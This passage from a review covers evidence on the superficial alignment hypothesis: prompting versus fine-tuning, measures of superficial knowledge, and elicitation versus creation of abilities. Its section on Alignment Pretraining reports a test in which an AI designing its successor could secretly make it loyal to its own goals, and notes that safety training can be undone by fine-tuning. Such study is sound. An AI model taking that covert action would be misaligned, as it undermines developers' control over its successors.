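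### The second turn

Lin and colleagues said that URIAL can handle longer conversations, and illustrated this with one about a Bloody Mary. Llama-2-7B stayed on the subject for four turns, but its second and fourth replies repeated the greeting "Hello!", as if each question began a new conversation. URIAL's examples all end after one answer, so nothing in the prompt shows that a conversation can continue. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding more single-turn examples lowered second-turn scores, eventually below those with no examples.

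Second-turn scores partly recovered when the prompt included examples with a follow-up question. Extending URIAL's three examples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding three two-turn ones from SkillMix, under a separate label, raised it to 6.71. This second prompt also raised Mistral-7B v0.2's score from 5.55 to 6.31. For both models, it closed roughly half of the gap to the tuned version, and six two-turn examples did no better than three. The poor second-turn scores in the main comparison therefore reflect a correctable flaw in the prompt as well as a limit of prompting.

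### The same examples, as a prompt or as training data

Official tuned models were trained on far more data than fits in a prompt, so comparing them with URIAL mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the data. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by using the same number of SkillMix examples for prompting and for SFT.

On the first turn, prompting and SFT scored almost the same for Mistral-7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. Beyond 50, SFT kept improving with more data. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score. A prompt is therefore a viable alternative to tuning for someone who has a few dozen good examples and wants single-turn answers.

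SFT raised Mistral's second-turn scores almost to the level of the official tuned version, even though none of the training examples had a second turn. Putting the same kind of examples in a prompt lowered those scores. This is a problem for treating a prompt as a substitute for tuning. Both methods can produce similar first answers from the same material, but what the model learns from SFT carries over to a situation the examples didn't cover.

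The researchers also measured how far each method moved Mistral's next-token probabilities from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence on 25 SkillMix answers. URIAL changed the probabilities substantially for only the first few tokens, and then the difference fell to about zero. SFT on just three examples left a lasting difference, and SFT on 4,000 left a larger one. This is consistent with the prompt mainly setting a style, because the answer's own text soon sets the style for the tokens that follow. Tuning evidently does something more, but the divergence alone doesn't show whether the lasting changes are useful.

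### Can a base model reproduce a tuned model's answers?

Quality ratings can't show whether a prompted base model gives the same answers as a tuned one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024; presented at NAACL 2025) compared the answers themselves. It used 434 questions on controversial topics (ConflictingQA) and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data (LIMA-OE), all of which have several defensible answers.

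Lake and colleagues first asked whether tuning removes useful information, since a tuned model's answers to a question vary less than a base model's. Llama-2-7B usually answered a controversial question with a yes or a no, while its chat version tended to present both sides in one long answer. GPT-4 generally rated a base model's answer as unhelpful when it contained something the chat version left out. They concluded that tuning filters and combines what the base model might say across many attempts.

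They then tried to make the base model imitate its chat version. To compare two answers, they reduced each to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out common words such as "the", and computed the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = stems found in both answers ÷ stems found in either answer

If two answers have 100 stems each and share 50, they score 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33. On LIMA-OE, the base model's answers with the best prompt scored 0.33 against the chat version's, while the chat version's own answers to the same question scored 0.34 against one another. On ConflictingQA, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues took this as further evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, reasoning that if a prompt can consistently evoke an ability, the model has it.

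But that prompt included a hint, which was GPT-4's summary of the chat version's own answer to the question. For the energy question, such a summary lists solar, wind, hydroelectric and other sources. The base model then had to expand the summary in the right style, which it did well. This doesn't show that it would have selected the same content unaided. The hint also supplies many of the words that the similarity score counts.

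Without a hint from the chat version's answer to the same question, the best prompt scored 0.27 on ConflictingQA. It used the chat version's answers to similar questions as examples. URIAL scored 0.24, and the question alone scored 0.11. Prompting thus made up much of the difference between 0.11 and 0.36, but still fell clearly short of 0.36.

The averaging method also favoured the base model. It had five attempts at each question and only the closest counted, while the chat version's 0.36 is an average over all pairs of its answers. The base model's average with the hint was 0.25. Lake and colleagues wanted to know whether the base model could produce such an answer at all, and counting the closest attempt is reasonable for that purpose. It is less informative about what a user who gets only one answer would see.

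URIAL also compared less favourably with the chat version in this study than in the 2023 test. Lin and colleagues had rated Llama-2-7B with URIAL slightly more helpful than its chat version, 4.22 to 4.10. Using the same rating instructions on LIMA-OE, Lake and colleagues scored the chat version at 4.94 and URIAL at 4.34. Even with the hint, the base model reached only 4.60. Their questions left out coding and other tasks with narrow solutions, and their open models had 7 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about harder tasks or larger models.

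The conclusion we can draw from a successful prompt also depends on the base model's training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that developers may have trained recent base models, including Llama and Mistral, on the output of other language models. A base model trained on many ChatGPT answers has already learned to write like an assistant, so a prompt only has to elicit that behavior. URIAL's success with such a model would still fit the hypothesis, because the model learned the behavior in pretraining, but it would not show that ordinary human writing is enough to teach a model to act as an assistant.

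## Does tuning teach abilities, knowledge and values, or only style?

Most tests of chat models measure how highly people or other models rate an answer. To find out whether tuning also changes what a model can do, Raghavendra and colleagues tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on tasks with checkable answers. They used increasingly large sets of examples for mathematics, coding, following precise instructions and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts.

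### Format comes quickly, reasoning slowly

On every task, scores rose roughly as a power law in the number of examples, D:

score ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the examples multiplies the score by the same factor, so if b were 5, a doubling would raise the score by about 15%. This relationship fitted the results up to the largest training sets, which had thousands of examples, but it can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

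The researchers tuned Llama-3 models on none, 100, 1,000 or all of the examples for mathematics and multihop questions, then had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. So for these tasks, a small set is enough to teach the expected format but not to get the best results. That contradicts LIMA's corollary, at least if "sufficiently" tuning a model includes making it good at mathematics.

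Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the extra examples may have taught the models to apply reasoning they already had, rather than a new ability. Models that were better at a task after pretraining were still better after tuning on the same examples, and larger models gained more from additional data.

### When a judge prefers the wrong answer

Raghavendra and colleagues then tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task. They scored both versions for accuracy and had GPT-4o compare their answers using LIMA's judging prompt.

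| | LIMA's examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Answer preferred by the judge, GSM8K | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Accuracy on multihop questions | 21% | 36% |
| Answer preferred by the judge, multihop | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. The percentages imply that the judge chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of the GSM8K questions. The LIMA version wrote like a chatbot, while the other had learned to answer in GSM8K's terse chain of sub-questions, and the judge evidently rewarded the chatbot style. On multihop questions, the judge's preference matched the accuracy scores, so judges are not always misled.

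Gudibande and colleagues had found the same weakness in human raters, so preference judgments like those in LIMA and URIAL are poor evidence about mathematical ability. They are more useful for evaluating open-ended chat, where clarity and a pleasant tone are part of a good answer. Part of the accuracy gap also comes from the choice of examples, as in Jha and colleagues' tests, because GSM8K's training examples closely resemble its test questions.

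### Teaching new facts

The claim that knowledge comes from pretraining is easier to test, because researchers can pick facts too recent for a model to have seen. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a multihop question, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

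They compared the base model with a version tuned on older multihop questions, which taught it to reason in steps but contained no recent news. Each model then received the new facts, either through further fine-tuning on the direct questions or as text in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Base: direct | Base: multihop | Reasoning-tuned: direct | Reasoning-tuned: multihop |
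|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new facts | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on them | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the fact in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Fine-tuning clearly can add knowledge. The model was trained on the direct questions, so those scores partly reflect memorization, but the multihop scores rose as well. This does little to weaken LIMA's definition, in which knowledge is learned "almost entirely" during pretraining, because that wording leaves room for a hundred later additions.

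The researchers also conclude that tuning for reasoning makes a model better at absorbing new facts. Their figures support this when the fact is in the prompt, where the tuned model gained 44 points on multihop questions and the base model gained 22. When the models were instead fine-tuned on the facts, the gains were nearly equal, at 28 and 25 points. Most of the tuned model's lead after fine-tuning existed before it had learned any of the new facts.

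### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked for the boundary between style and ability inside the model. A model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The output layer, a single table of weights W, then converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token:

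scores = W × h

Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as what a base model can gain when only W changes. The layers before it, which relate the words of a text to one another, stay as pretraining left them. The researchers added an adjustment to W and trained it to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the tuned model. They then measured how much of the tuned model's improvement over the base model this recovered. These shares follow from their scores:

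| Test | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text (Toxigen) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding the most harmful answers (AdvBench) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 94% | 67% | 74% | 74% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 53% | 62% | 25% | 38% |

For the two Llama-2 models together, the new output layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. By this definition, almost all of the measured safety training is superficial, but much of the improvement in mathematics is not.

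One GSM8K question asks for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The Llama-2 base model adds the three prices and gets $203. With the new output layer, it opens with "To find the total cost" and multiplies each price by the right quantity to get $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly adds these up to $894. The chat version gives the correct total, $694.

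Chen and colleagues regard the orderly layout as style and the sum as deeper knowledge. But the new layout also led the model to multiply, which it had failed to do before, so changing the output layer affected more than the wording. The definition may also misclassify an ability the model already has as deeper knowledge. If a new output layer can't produce the right sum, the earlier layers might lack the ability, or they might have it in a form that one table of weights can't use.

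### How many bits does a task need?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid dividing knowledge into superficial and deep. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to make it good at a task. A task, in their definition, consists of possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

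C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program when it can also use the model's weights, θ

The first quantity minus the second is the information that the model contains about the task. A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems would presumably be very long without a language model, since it must handle English as well as arithmetic, but it might need only a few instructions if it can use the model's weights. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model can reach a high score on many complex, useful tasks with a short program.

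No general method can compute the length of the shortest program. The researchers therefore build working programs and measure their lengths, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. Some programs contain a prompt, others contain training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and others contain small sets of added weights. The length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries or the model. The researchers use the model to compress any text in the program, so the more predictable a sentence is to the model, the fewer bits it takes.

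On GSM8K, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That is 545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, and at least 2,080 of the bits are code. A program that small could hardly teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 150 kilobytes, some 275 times as long, and even the longest programs did not improve much on that.

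The pattern was different for SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion weights. Before post-training, its best GSM8K score was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about 5 × 10^10 bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. After post-training, SmolLM3 could reach 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference. Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best GSM8K score before post-training, and almost nothing afterward. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

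The size of this collapse is uncertain. The researchers note that both models' post-training data already included training material for GSM8K and the instruction-following test. The 6.2 gigabytes is also only an upper limit. The compressed GSM8K training set takes about 3 × 10^7 bits, so a program that stored the examples and repeated the training could in principle be over a thousand times shorter than one that stores the resulting weights.

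### The reply to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that whether a few examples are enough depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes can be enough to reach 72%, while the last few points require far more information, so their definition always includes a target score. On this account, the power law and the 545-byte program are compatible.

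They reply to Chen and colleagues that the output layer is a poor place to look for superficial knowledge. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than those from other methods. They also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a single table of weights can extract it. This is a good objection to using Chen and colleagues' shares to measure what tuning adds, but it does not undermine the finding that safety behaviour was easier to recover than mathematics.

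The redefined hypothesis survives these criticisms partly because it is a weaker claim than LIMA's, which covered almost all of a model's knowledge and abilities. The new version requires only that "many" tasks become simple, so a task that remains hard doesn't count against it. It also has no cutoff for a short program or a high score, because the researchers found no principled way to choose one. They also can't measure how complex a task is without a model, so they can't directly calculate how much of the information came from pretraining.

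The new definition also drops the claim that tuning teaches formats. Program length measures the amount of added information, whatever its kind. The hundred news events would fit in a few kilobytes, yet they are knowledge the model lacked, while an unusual writing style might take many examples to convey. A task's needing few additional bits is therefore strong evidence that pretraining supplied most of what the task requires, but it doesn't show that the rest is style. The new definition can be measured, though, and it covers mathematics and translation, for which LIMA offered almost no evidence.

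### Drawing out abilities or creating them

Lambert holds that post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do, but that this is still a major change. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a March 2025 post on his newsletter Interconnects, he compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, which teams keep for the season while gaining a great deal of speed from better aerodynamics. He cites OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions through better post-training, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

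Lambert agrees with LIMA that a few thousand examples can transform a model's behaviour, but he calls the effect of post-training "far from 'superficial'". His main evidence is that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on other reasoning tests. A few thousand such problems can achieve more than millions of worked examples. He takes this as a sign that the skills were latent, since so few problems could hardly have taught them from nothing.

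He accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, but thinks it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. This is sensible advice for a developer, but it is hard to refute as a theory, because one can attribute almost any improvement to something latent in a web-sized body of text.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a test based on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a given budget of attempts and computation. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours already in that set more likely, and creation if it adds new ones. Either can raise a model's score, so a higher score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

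Their argument uses a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its base version. If p(y) is the base model's probability of an answer y, R(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 2% of the time, so the wrong answer is thirty times as likely. If only the right answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.2, training multiplies its probability relative to the wrong answer by e^5, or about 148. The right answer is now about five times as likely as the wrong one. On a test that allows one attempt, the model seems to have gained an ability, but a few hundred samples from the base model would have included the right answer several times. Because training multiplies the base model's probabilities, no reward can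 raise the probability of an answer for which p(y) is zero.

Li and Liu distinguish this from problems where success depends on a long series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never solves them. Training can then create an ability if combined with a change in how the model finds answers, such as a search that saves promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or outside tools. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can also create one. Knowing whether developers used SFT or reinforcement learning therefore isn't enough to tell whether training created an ability.

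This is a clearer test than asking whether a skill was latent, and it would improve most of the experiments above. For example, Raghavendra and colleagues could have checked how often the base model solved a problem in a hundred attempts. But *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation* contains no experiments, and what it counts as accessible depends on how many attempts are allowed. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so an answer that is inaccessible in ten attempts may be accessible in ten thousand. Someone still has to decide how many attempts are reasonable, much as Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave open how short a program must be.

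### Where values come from

LIMA's definition covers knowledge and abilities but not values. A model's tendency to behave well could also come from either pretraining or tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving well in one case and badly in the other.

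The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the base models, prompted to act as an AI assistant, picked the misaligned action. None of the synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the last column.

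| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations and then training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the one pretrained on ordinary text chose it 34% of the time. The tuning was meant to make both models safe, but they kept dispositions acquired in pretraining.

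After post-training, the model whose training data included text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The post-training examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or seeking power. More relevant examples might have narrowed the gap. The models were small, the questions offered only two options, and the training didn't include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which is now common.

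Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. That last stage used about a billion tokens, fewer than the SFT that followed it. The content of the documents seems to have mattered more than how early they appeared in training, so these results don't show that values are fixed in the long first stage and that later training can only change how the model expresses them.

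However, safety training is brittle when its effect is concentrated in the first words of an answer, and later fine-tuning can undo it, as Huang, Chen and Dong discuss in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026).
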